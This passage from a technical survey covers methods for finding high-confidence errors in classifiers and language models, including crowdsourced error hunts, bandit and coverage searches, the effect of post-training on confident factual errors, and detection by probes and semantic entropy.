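To find the unknown unknowns, they paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to submit the addresses of pages that the classifier would get wrong. At first the workers waited up to a few hours for a human judge to confirm each error. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately, but most submissions were harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful, which were easier to find. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the task in two, with one group looking only for offensive pages that the classifier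 had not flagged.

In the final version, workers earned one cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents when confidence was close to 100%. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence.

For comparison, students checked pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of confidence, a standard method that finds more errors than purely random sampling. They found errors in 16% of the pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier, compared with over 25% and 27% of the pages the workers submitted. About a quarter of the errors the workers found, or roughly 7 in every 100 submissions, were offensive pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the students found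 were near misses.

The comparison somewhat favours the workers, because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, and the pages they looked at and rejected don't count. Their success rate also can't be used to estimate how often the classifier is wrong in normal use, which requires a random audit. But they found many errors among the classifier's most confident predictions, where the students found few.

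In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis argued that people are good at this because they can imagine cases missing from a dataset, while a learning system treats its data as if it covered every case. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes a similar search that Google later opened to the public. Participants looked through a large image collection for real photographs likely to fool a classifier because the subject was rare or the angle or setting was misleading.

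### An algorithm that chooses what to label

A deployer often has a fixed set of classifier outputs and can check only some of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed an algorithm to choose which ones to check. It uses each input's features and the classifier's answer and confidence, but doesn't need access to the classifier's workings or training data. A person provides the true label of each input the algorithm selects, up to a fixed budget.

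1. The user picks the class in which wrong answers do the most harm, such as "cat". The algorithm collects every input that the classifier put in that class with confidence above 0.65.
2. It divides these inputs into groups, each with a short description, such as a combination of words or image patches. A good group contains inputs with similar features and similar confidence, which differ from those in other groups. The algorithm repeatedly adds the description that covers the most ungrouped inputs for its cost, until every input has a group.
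3. It asks for the label of one random input from each group.
4. After that, it always samples from the group with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus.

The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 for a right answer, minus a small charge for the cost of labelling. The uncertainty bonus for group i is

√(2 log N ÷ Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the weighted number of labels already taken from that group and N is the total for all groups. The average reward draws the search back to groups where it has found errors, while the bonus sends it to groups it has hardly tried. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

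The labels need weights because labelling an input removes it from the unlabelled inputs in its group, which changes the share of errors among the rest. A label taken when 40 inputs remained unlabelled has a weight of 0.75 once only 30 remain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on the white-dog problem, using a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats that were not black. The groups included white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm sampled the two dog groups often and the white cats less often, because the training data had included white cats and the classifier made few errors on them. It kept sampling the chihuahuas until it had labelled them all.

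They also tested it on three text tasks. In two, they had removed certain kinds of sentences from the training data, and in the third, a classifier trained on electronics reviews had to judge book reviews. They measured each method's regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best group. When every method used the same groups, their selection rule had the lowest regret on three of the four tasks. On the book reviews, an existing bandit rule did slightly better with one of its settings. On the photographs, the complete method also beat sampling at random, choosing the images the classifier was least confident about, and choosing the images least like the training data.

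The method assumes that confident errors are concentrated in certain kinds of input and that the available features can distinguish those kinds. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that if the features can't distinguish them, no learning method can do better than blind search.

### Rewarding variety

Rewarding a bandit algorithm equally for every error gives it no incentive to find new kinds, and a developer learns little more from five near-identical errors than from one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran such an algorithm on a classifier whose training data contained no black cats. Most of the first errors it found were tabby cats of the same pattern near a cage, all of which the classifier had labelled as dogs.

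Their alternative scores the whole set of errors found so far:

coverage = Σ c × (similarity to the nearest error found), summed over all inputs in the search

At each step, the search multiplies each input's estimated chance of error by its expected gain in coverage, then picks the input with the highest product. The estimated chance of error starts from c, the classifier's confidence in the input, and is updated for each group of inputs as labels arrive. A second misclassified tabby near a cage adds almost nothing to coverage, while a new kind of error adds a lot, especially if it resembles many other inputs that the classifier is confident about.

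On versions of the same four tasks, the search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit. It reached 48% to 74% of the score of a search given the location of every error in advance. The bandit's lower score is unsurprising because, as Bansal and Weld acknowledge, it was not designed to maximise coverage.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each of the four datasets, with 100 labels per search. On all four, labelling the least confident inputs gave better coverage than the coverage search, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette explain that an error raises the score if it lies near confident inputs, even if the error itself is not very confident. A search can therefore score well by collecting many errors just above the 0.65 cutoff, where they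 are easy to find.

### Finding more errors than confidence predicts

The cutoff itself was a weakness of all this work. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.65, so a search can find plenty of "high-confidence" errors there without discovering anything unexpected. Few operators would accept such answers unread. Maurer and Bennette therefore proposed measuring a search by its standardised discovery ratio:

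ratio = errors found ÷ Σ (1 − c), summed over the inputs labelled

The denominator is the number of errors a calibrated classifier would be expected to make on those inputs. A ratio of 1 means the search found as many errors as the confidence implied. In the earlier example of 80,000 accepted outputs with confidence 0.98, a random sample would have an expected ratio of 1. A search that found the 4,000 difficult outputs, which are wrong 38.1% of the time, would have a ratio of about 19.

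One search method is based on the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. Each error found adds log(1/(1 − c)) to the search's score, where c is the classifier's confidence. This is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.6 at 0.99. A larger average distance between an input and the nearest error found lowers the score, which encourages the search to spread out. A small statistical model, refitted after each label, estimates which inputs the classifier is likely to have got wrong.

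On two sets of sentences about films, this search did about as well as the bandit, the coverage search and labelling the least confident inputs. The classifiers were most overconfident on these sentences just above the cutoff, where every method searched. On the book reviews and the animal photographs, overconfidence was greatest at higher confidence, and this search typically had the highest ratio. For the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the other two.

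### Small changes to an image as a guide

These searches all learn from the labels they receive. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) uses a warning sign that needs no labels, which is how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its answer. If an image needs much less change than others classified with the same confidence, the classifier may be relying on something fragile.

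The method starts with a copy of the image altered so heavily that the classifier labels it differently. It then moves the copy towards the original in many small steps, keeping the different label, until the two are close. The average difference between their pixels measures how much change was needed to get a different label. A curve fitted to all the images gives the usual amount of change at each level of confidence, and an image's adversarial distance is its actual amount minus the usual one. People then label the images with the lowest distances.

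This study comes closest to testing a calibrated system. The researchers used a cat-and-dog classifier trained without black cats, a face classifier trained on colour images but tested on greyscale ones, and a footwear classifier trained for too long. After training, they corrected each classifier's confidence by temperature scaling on a separate set of images. They ran each search 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images, with 50 labels per run.

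After the correction, the cat-and-dog classifier showed very little overconfidence on the test images. Random sampling, the bandit, the coverage search and labelling the least confident images all found errors at about the expected rate. The adversarial-distance search found four times the expected number in its first 20 labels, and more than twice the expected number over all 50. Many of these errors were dogs with light fur or on a light background, which fits the gap in the training data. The adversarial-distance search also had the highest ratio of found to expected errors on the other two tasks, though on the greyscale faces the other methods found nearly twice as many errors as expected.

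The cat-and-dog result is an example of grouping loss, and the search could pick out the images responsible for it. A high ratio in a selected set therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is overconfident overall, as Bennette and colleagues point out.

The search found fewer errors in total than labelling the least confident images did, so it doesn't replace reviewing doubtful outputs. It helps check outputs that would otherwise go unread, but it requires running the classifier many extra times on each image.

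Bennette and colleagues also looked into the worry about near-identical errors, and found that all the searches spread their labels about equally widely. But they measured this over all the labelled images, not just the errors, and judged similarity from the pixels, so a search could score well and still keep finding the same kind of mistake.

### Whether confident errors cluster

*Beat the Machine* provided the first evidence that a classifier's confident errors follow patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones, using only misclassified pages that workers had found. It did well on similar pages it had not seen, so it had learned patterns in the errors. A model trained on the errors the students had found did less well, and neither model did well on the other group's errors. The workers seem to have reached parts of the web that the standard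 check had missed. Some of the pattern may come from the workers, though, because those who found a kind of page that paid had good reason to look for more like it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how unevenly confident errors were distributed among their groups. Entropy is lower when the errors are concentrated in fewer groups, and it was 32% to 37% lower than when they shuffled the inputs at random among groups of the same sizes. However, they had deliberately created the gaps in the training data or moved the classifier to a different kind of text. Such errors have a single known cause, so they are more likely to cluster than an ordinary system's errors.

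Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They trained models to predict whether students in six university courses would pass, based on how the students used online videos and quizzes. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the wrong outcome a probability of at least 0.75. In one online course with 15,394 students, the model made confident errors on about 2% of them, or more than 300 people.

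The researchers then tested whether 45 measures of behaviour, plus gender and region of origin, could explain who these students were. These explained little of the variation, and almost none in one online course. A few habits were linked to confident errors, such as frequently starting and stopping a video in courses that combined online preparation with classroom teaching. Successful students did this often, but struggling students might too, and the data didn't include what each student already knew. When the information that separates errors from right answers is missing, sorting inputs by their recorded features can't group the errors together.

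The result is weaker than it looks because the analysis fitted a linear model to a single scale from 0 to 2, running from confident correct predictions through doubtful ones to confident errors. This treats a confident error as a more extreme case of doubt. A method designed to find small clusters might have found clusters that this one missed.

### Retraining on the errors found

If confident errors do cluster, correcting a few examples should also correct others like them. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tested this in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, using two language models fine-tuned as text classifiers, the small BERT and the larger Llama 2 7B. To get enough errors, they used software that changed words or letters without changing the right answer. An error again counted as confident if the model's confidence was at least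 0.65.

For each error, a person or GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, suggested what had caused it, then proposed a different cause that might produce other errors. The person or model then wrote new labelled training examples to fit these explanations. In one film review, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" had caused a confident error, so one participant wrote a new review that used both words. The new examples added 2% to the training data. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the classifiers on the same number of errors they had already found, with the labels corrected.

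Adding up the results for three tasks and two kinds of text change gives these totals:

| | Confident errors, BERT | Confident errors, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9,972 | 4,127 |
| Retrained on corrected errors | 8,865 | 3,853 |
| Retrained on examples written by people | 8,503 | 3,425 |
| Retrained on examples written by GPT-3.5 | 7,704 | 3,237 |

New examples helped more than corrected errors, but even the best method left 78% of the confident errors overall. Examples written by people removed 56% of BERT's confident errors in one test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, but increased the errors by 5% in a test of whether a sentence answered a question, apparently because several participants had misunderstood the task. The human examples cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's cost $46. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed.

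Planted gaps were much easier to repair. Lippmann and colleagues removed film reviews containing certain positive or negative words, then trained a simpler classifier on the rest. They described the gap themselves and had ChatGPT write sentences to fill it. Confident errors fell by 74% to 81%. This probably overstates what the method can do, since a real deployer wouldn't know what was missing. Errors also fell by 55% in a classifier trained on all the reviews, which means that much of the improvement had nothing to do with the planted gap.

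### Language models in the search

GPT-3.5 helped explain errors that other software had produced. People and algorithms can also search for errors together. In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), software writes simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and a bandit algorithm chooses which rule to test. A worker then tries to find an example that fits the rule but belongs to a different class. On three datasets, this method found confident errors more efficiently than the methods Vandenhof and Law compared it with.

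*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) introduced stochastic error ascent, which uses a fixed budget to search a very large collection of facts for questions that a language model gets wrong. The method found about 41 times as many errors as ACD and 27% more than AutoBencher, two earlier automated methods. Each error cost about 1/599 as much to find as with ACD and 1/9 as much as with AutoBencher. Human checkers accepted all the generated questions, and the errors formed distinct clusters for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini.

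The method can search far more material than paid workers could read, but it counts every wrong answer, whatever the model's confidence. To find high-confidence errors, researchers would also need to measure the model's confidence in each answer and compare the number of errors with the number that this confidence implies. The results also depend on the questions the search starts from. The researchers tried to extend the search by training a small model to predict where the language model would fail, but the small model's accuracy on new questions was below 70%. Although the known errors formed clear clusters, finding new errors still required asking the language model questions and checking its answers.

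## Language models that are certain of a wrong answer

Stochastic error ascent counts every wrong answer, whatever the model's confidence in it. Other researchers have studied only the wrong answers to which a language model gives a high probability. Their counts, given below, show what these errors consist of and how ordinary training produces them. They can't show how many high-confidence errors remain after calibration training, because none of the models in these experiments had it. In the experiment described earlier, such training lowered a Llama model's confidence in most of its wrong answers.

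### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, producing a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, with their post-trained versions. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which was built from the Wikidata database, and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

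Each model wrote its answer by picking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Its confidence in the answer was the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities, and a wrong answer counted as a high-confidence error if that mean was 0.95 or above.

| | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
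|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, because they gave two to four times as many answers with confidence of 0.95 or above and those answers were wrong three to ten times as often. The higher error rate matters more to an operator. If an operator reviews only answers with confidence below 0.95, a calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers accepted without review. All five base models met that standard, but after post-training, between a tenth and a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong.

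The exact multiples are unreliable because Huang and colleagues give different counts for the same models in different analyses. The post-trained Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 in a breakdown by question set. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown. Confident errors increase about tenfold or more in both.

Faulty answer keys explain few of these confident errors. Two annotators who didn't know which model had written each answer checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493. One of the exceptions was the answer "Woodstock" for Winston Churchill's birthplace. The key had Blenheim Palace, which is in Woodstock.

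### What the errors consist of

One model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, with a confidence of 0.992. Another placed the Battle of Waterloo in France, at 0.989, and gave Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, at 0.995. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors from their audit into four types:

- close neighbours in the same narrow subject, such as Fleming for John le Carré, another author of Cold War spy novels (44.2%)
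- a more prominent example in place of the right one, such as Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, for Regina, its capital (31.8%)
- a famous contemporary, such as Yukio Mishima for Yasunari Kawabata, who won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature (14.6%)
- plausible inventions, such as a made-up founding year for a university (9.4%)

Most of these would look reasonable to a reader who didn't already know the answer.

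Confident errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month in PopQA's data.

The models were also further from the right answer on more obscure facts. Huang and colleagues ranked the first token of the right answer among all the tokens the model could have written. Its median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen on TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, and 42 and 16 on PopQA. So in some confident errors the right answer was among the model's leading candidates, while in others the model had little information to draw on.

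### Chat format and changed weights

A post-trained model usually receives each question in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This format might raise confidence by itself, apart from any effect of post-training on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the questions as plain text.

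| | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even with plain-text prompts, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the changed weights clearly matter. Dropping the chat format removed 49% of the extra errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. These figures, from Huang and colleagues, hardly support their conclusion that the weights account for most of the increase. The comparison is also flawed because the base models saw two sample questions with short answers before each real one, while the plain-text prompt for the post-trained models had no samples.

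A second experiment followed Tülu 3, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B, through its training, using the copies published after each stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after fine-tuning on sample answers, 621 after training on human-style preferences, and 852 after reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, then 12%, then 13%. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length can't explain the rise.

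Answer length does distort the measure in other models. After fine-tuning, a version of Mistral made 13 confident errors, down from 186, because it had begun to answer in full sentences. Ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have many alternatives, so they pulled the average probability below the 0.95 cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

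### Certainty forms in the last layers

A language model passes text through layers, 32 in Mistral-7B, and converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Huang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to earlier layers, to see which answer the model would have given at each one.

Researchers measured the margin between the scores of the two highest-scoring tokens. A margin of m makes the top token e^m times as probable as the second. Through the first 26 layers of Mistral-7B, the margin stayed at or below 0.3, so the top token was at most 1.35 times as probable. Within the next three layers it passed 4, where the top token is about 55 times as probable. On a question about Waterloo, "Belgium" ranked second in the middle of the network but had dropped to eighteenth by the second-to-last layer.

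Confident right answers developed in almost the same way, so certainty that appears only in the late layers does not indicate an error. In the post-trained Mistral, the answer's eventual first token became the top-ranked candidate and stayed there from layer 27.3 on average when the answer was right and 28.4 when it was wrong. The base model's figures were similar. Post-training makes many more wrong answers follow this pattern, but these models reach all their confident answers this way.

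Huang and colleagues infer that a confident error gives no early warning inside the model, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the internal activity of versions of Mistral-7B. At the sixteenth layer, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The logit lens can miss such information because it shows only what the model's final step can decode.

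Calibration training depends on the kind of internal signal that the probes detected. This signal is fairly strong even among answers with confidence above 0.95, so the training could probably lower the confidence of many of these errors. It could not do so for all of them, because an AUROC of 0.78 is well short of perfect separation.

### A gap that training keeps widening

The cause that Huang and colleagues propose lies in preference training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and train the model to favour the preferred one. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss for each pair is

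−log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here Δ measures how much training has widened the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and β is a constant. The training pressure to widen the gap further is

β ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ))

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ has magnitude β/2 at the start and about β/56 once βΔ reaches 4, but it never falls to zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model has grounds for its choice. Even when the model knows nothing about the subject, training can therefore reduce the loss by making the preferred answer look more certain.

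The argument is plausible but incomplete. The gap can also widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, and this need not make any answer nearly certain. The proof covers the pairs used in training, but the errors occur on other questions. In Tülu 3, confident errors had already quadrupled before preference training began, and they rose by another 37% in the stage after preference training. Preference training seems to be one cause among several. Qwen3-8B's margins showed no runaway growth under the same method.

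Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by putting a ceiling on the gap. They replaced βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and

3.8 × exp(−H ÷ log V)

where H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction for the first token, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls to 1.4 when it has no idea. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it stops pushing on the model.

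The post-trained Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before extra training. Each method was then used to train it on 3,000 preference pairs, with up to ten passes through the pairs.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard method | Confident errors, with ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
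| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The largest reduction, 35.3%, came after eight passes, in what Huang and colleagues call a stress test. Most of it came from preventing confident errors that the standard method added. The ceiling removed only 3.5% of the confident errors the model made before the extra training after eight passes, and 8.4% after ten. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling but fell to 42.9% with the standard method. The ceiling did not make the model calibrated, however. ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for the standard method.

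### Remedies applied after training

Many operators can't retrain the model they use. Huang and colleagues therefore tested five remedies that don't change the model's weights: telling the model to admit when it doesn't know, asking it to review its answer, sampling several answers, contrasting late layers with earlier ones, and withholding answers with high entropy. They ran them on equal numbers of confident wrong and confident right answers from four post-trained models, and required each remedy to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

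Under that rule, no remedy removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. That figure overstates the benefit, because a control run with no remedy removed 3.7% of the errors for one model and 3.2% for another. Sampling helped little because the models mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

The methods that removed more errors also removed many right answers. Inviting Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" removed 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. When the researchers asked a version of Tülu 3 to check its answers, it gave up 99.5% of the wrong ones but kept only 1.9% of the right ones. It had apparently learned to withdraw its answer whenever someone questioned it.

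Raising the threshold helped only a little more. Of 5,537 answers that Mistral gave with confidence of at least 0.95, 74.6% were right. Discarding the 20% of these answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy to 77.7%. For Qwen, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%.

Supplying outside information worked better. Huang and colleagues gave Mistral a passage or database entry containing the right answer for each of 1,404 confident errors. This corrected more than half of them, although about three in ten stayed wrong. But a system that searches only when the model's confidence is low would not have searched for any of these answers.

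### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model that is certain of a wrong answer may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and still produced something else. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer.

To sort questions into known and unknown for each model, the researchers asked each question six times, once taking the most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. Each prompt began with three sample questions and answers. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the key and as unknown if none did. The researchers excluded the rest, which made up at most 5.3% of questions for any model. For the three base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions counted as known,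 as did about a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

The researchers then asked the known questions again in different words. Some prompts included an instruction to be truthful, some used a persona, some described two students taking a hard test and contained spelling mistakes, and some imitated ordinary requests for help. The model now answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

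Six matching answers might still be a poor test of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues checked it by steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers. They recorded the activity for right and wrong answers, averaged each, and applied

new state = old state + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

to 48 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The constant α sets the strength of the push. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the right answer stored somewhere. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones.

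The difference appeared for every model and every type of prompt, which supports the division into known and unknown. But steering failed on about four-fifths of the errors it should have been able to correct. It may also have worked partly by cancelling the effect of the new wording, which had caused the errors on known questions.

To measure certainty, Simhi and colleagues used the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure they chose the threshold that minimised

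(wrong answers above the threshold) + (right answers below it)

on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

This range can't be compared directly with the counts at 0.95. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used a fitted threshold that was just 0.5 for one set of Mistral's answers. Many operators would send answers with a probability that low for review. Post-training again made the model more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

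Errors made with certainty tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt was worded differently. The earlier study compared a prompt in a child's voice with the one about the two students. Among the TriviaQA questions that the post-trained Mistral got wrong with certainty under either prompt, it got 36% wrong with certainty under both. For random groups of errors of the same size, the overlap was 8%. An operator who found such an error could therefore expect it to recur fairly often when users phrased the question differently.

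Simhi and colleagues then measured what share of the high-certainty errors on known questions each remedy caught. Remedies that withhold uncertain answers do well on average because most errors, between 57% and 91% here, are uncertain. They miss high-certainty errors almost by definition, so their poor score on them is unsurprising. A more informative result is that prompting the model to reflect on its answer also worked acceptably on some general measures, but worst of all on high-certainty errors.

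Probes that read the model's internal activity did almost as well on errors the model was certain of as on other errors. When the researchers raised the share of these high-certainty errors in a probe's training examples to 65%, the probe beat the other remedies on them by 1% to 5%, but it still missed many. All the known-question errors came from prompts the researchers had written to provoke mistakes, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

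### Switching off attention heads

If specific parts of a model caused its confident errors, an engineer could switch those parts off. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried switching off attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand.

1. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into four classes, by whether each was right and whether its confidence was at least 0.5.
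2. For each class, they attached a dial between 0 and 1 to every head and adjusted the dials so that the model kept giving the same answers. They did this once with a bonus for turning heads off and once with a bonus for leaving them on. A head that stayed on both times counted as supporting that class.
3. They listed the heads that supported confident errors, together with those that did not support confident right answers, and ranked them by the strength of the effect.
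4. They switched off the top six to eight for every question.

The procedure needed fewer than 50 sample questions and improved calibration modestly. On MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049, compared with 0.057 after temperature scaling, and accuracy was about the same. On a set of medical entrance questions, ECE was 0.037 instead of 0.056.

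Little of this improvement came from the confident errors. In a group of only wrong answers, ECE is the average confidence, so a lower ECE means the model has become less sure of them. Ren and colleagues found such a drop on all five question sets, but it was smaller than the gain in confidence on right answers whose confidence had been below 0.5. With four options, 0.5 is also far too low a threshold for accepting an answer that nobody will review.

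A further test casts doubt on the idea that certain heads are responsible for confident errors. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads that supported such errors, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 21%. The model appears to need the heads that support confident errors for its right answers too.

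### Guessing is different from being confident

All these experiments used fairly small open models. For the leading commercial models, the closest regular measurement comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. It deducts marks for wrong answers but not for admitting ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so a model scores best on them by attempting every question.

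The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

At the launch, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. In one of its later rankings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Neither was among the three models with the lowest guess rates, which were 1%, 12% and 13%.

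The guess rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60% of all questions correctly and has a guess rate of 50%, its error rate is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20% of all questions. A model can also get a low guess rate by declining nearly every question that is difficult for it. The model with the 1% guess rate, MiniCPM5-1B, is very small.

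The guess rate also does not measure confidence. It shows how often a model answers when it should decline, but not how sure the model is. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.3 counts the same as one with 0.99, although a review threshold would stop the first and accept the second, so the rate does not show how many wrong answers would pass the threshold. A model could guess on every question and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave its guesses suitably low confidence. Calibration rewards such as RLCR encourage this, because a guess with honestly stated confidence receives a higher reward on average than a refusal.

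## Asking again and asking other models

A wrong answer can have both high stated confidence and high token probabilities. An operator who trusts neither signal can check for agreement instead, by asking the same model several times or asking several models once each. Both checks rely on right answers agreeing and wrong answers varying, so they miss errors that recur across attempts or models.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

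The best-known way to ask again is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method has three steps:

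1. Ask the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), then compute

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c), summed over the groups.

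If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, P(c) can be the share of answers that fall in group c. Ten answers that all mean the same thing then give an entropy of 0. Three meanings split five, three and two give 1.03, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on exact wording. None of these models had calibration training. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When a model gave the full launch date of a British television service in some samples and only the year in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a right answer.

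Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training. Their average covers all kinds of errors, so it doesn't show how badly the method does on consistent ones.

### Errors that come back every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's most probable answer to a question with 15 more answers drawn with some randomness. If the most probable answer was wrong, they called it a self-consistent error when all 15 others matched it in meaning, and an inconsistent error when any of them differed.

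The test is a little lenient because Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a one-word answer has a probability of 0.80 at the normal temperature and its only rival has 0.20. At 0.5, the answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples will match about 40% of the time. The model therefore gives some self-consistent errors a probability far below 99%.

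They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, asking again is less likely to reveal the error.

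They then tested several error-detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
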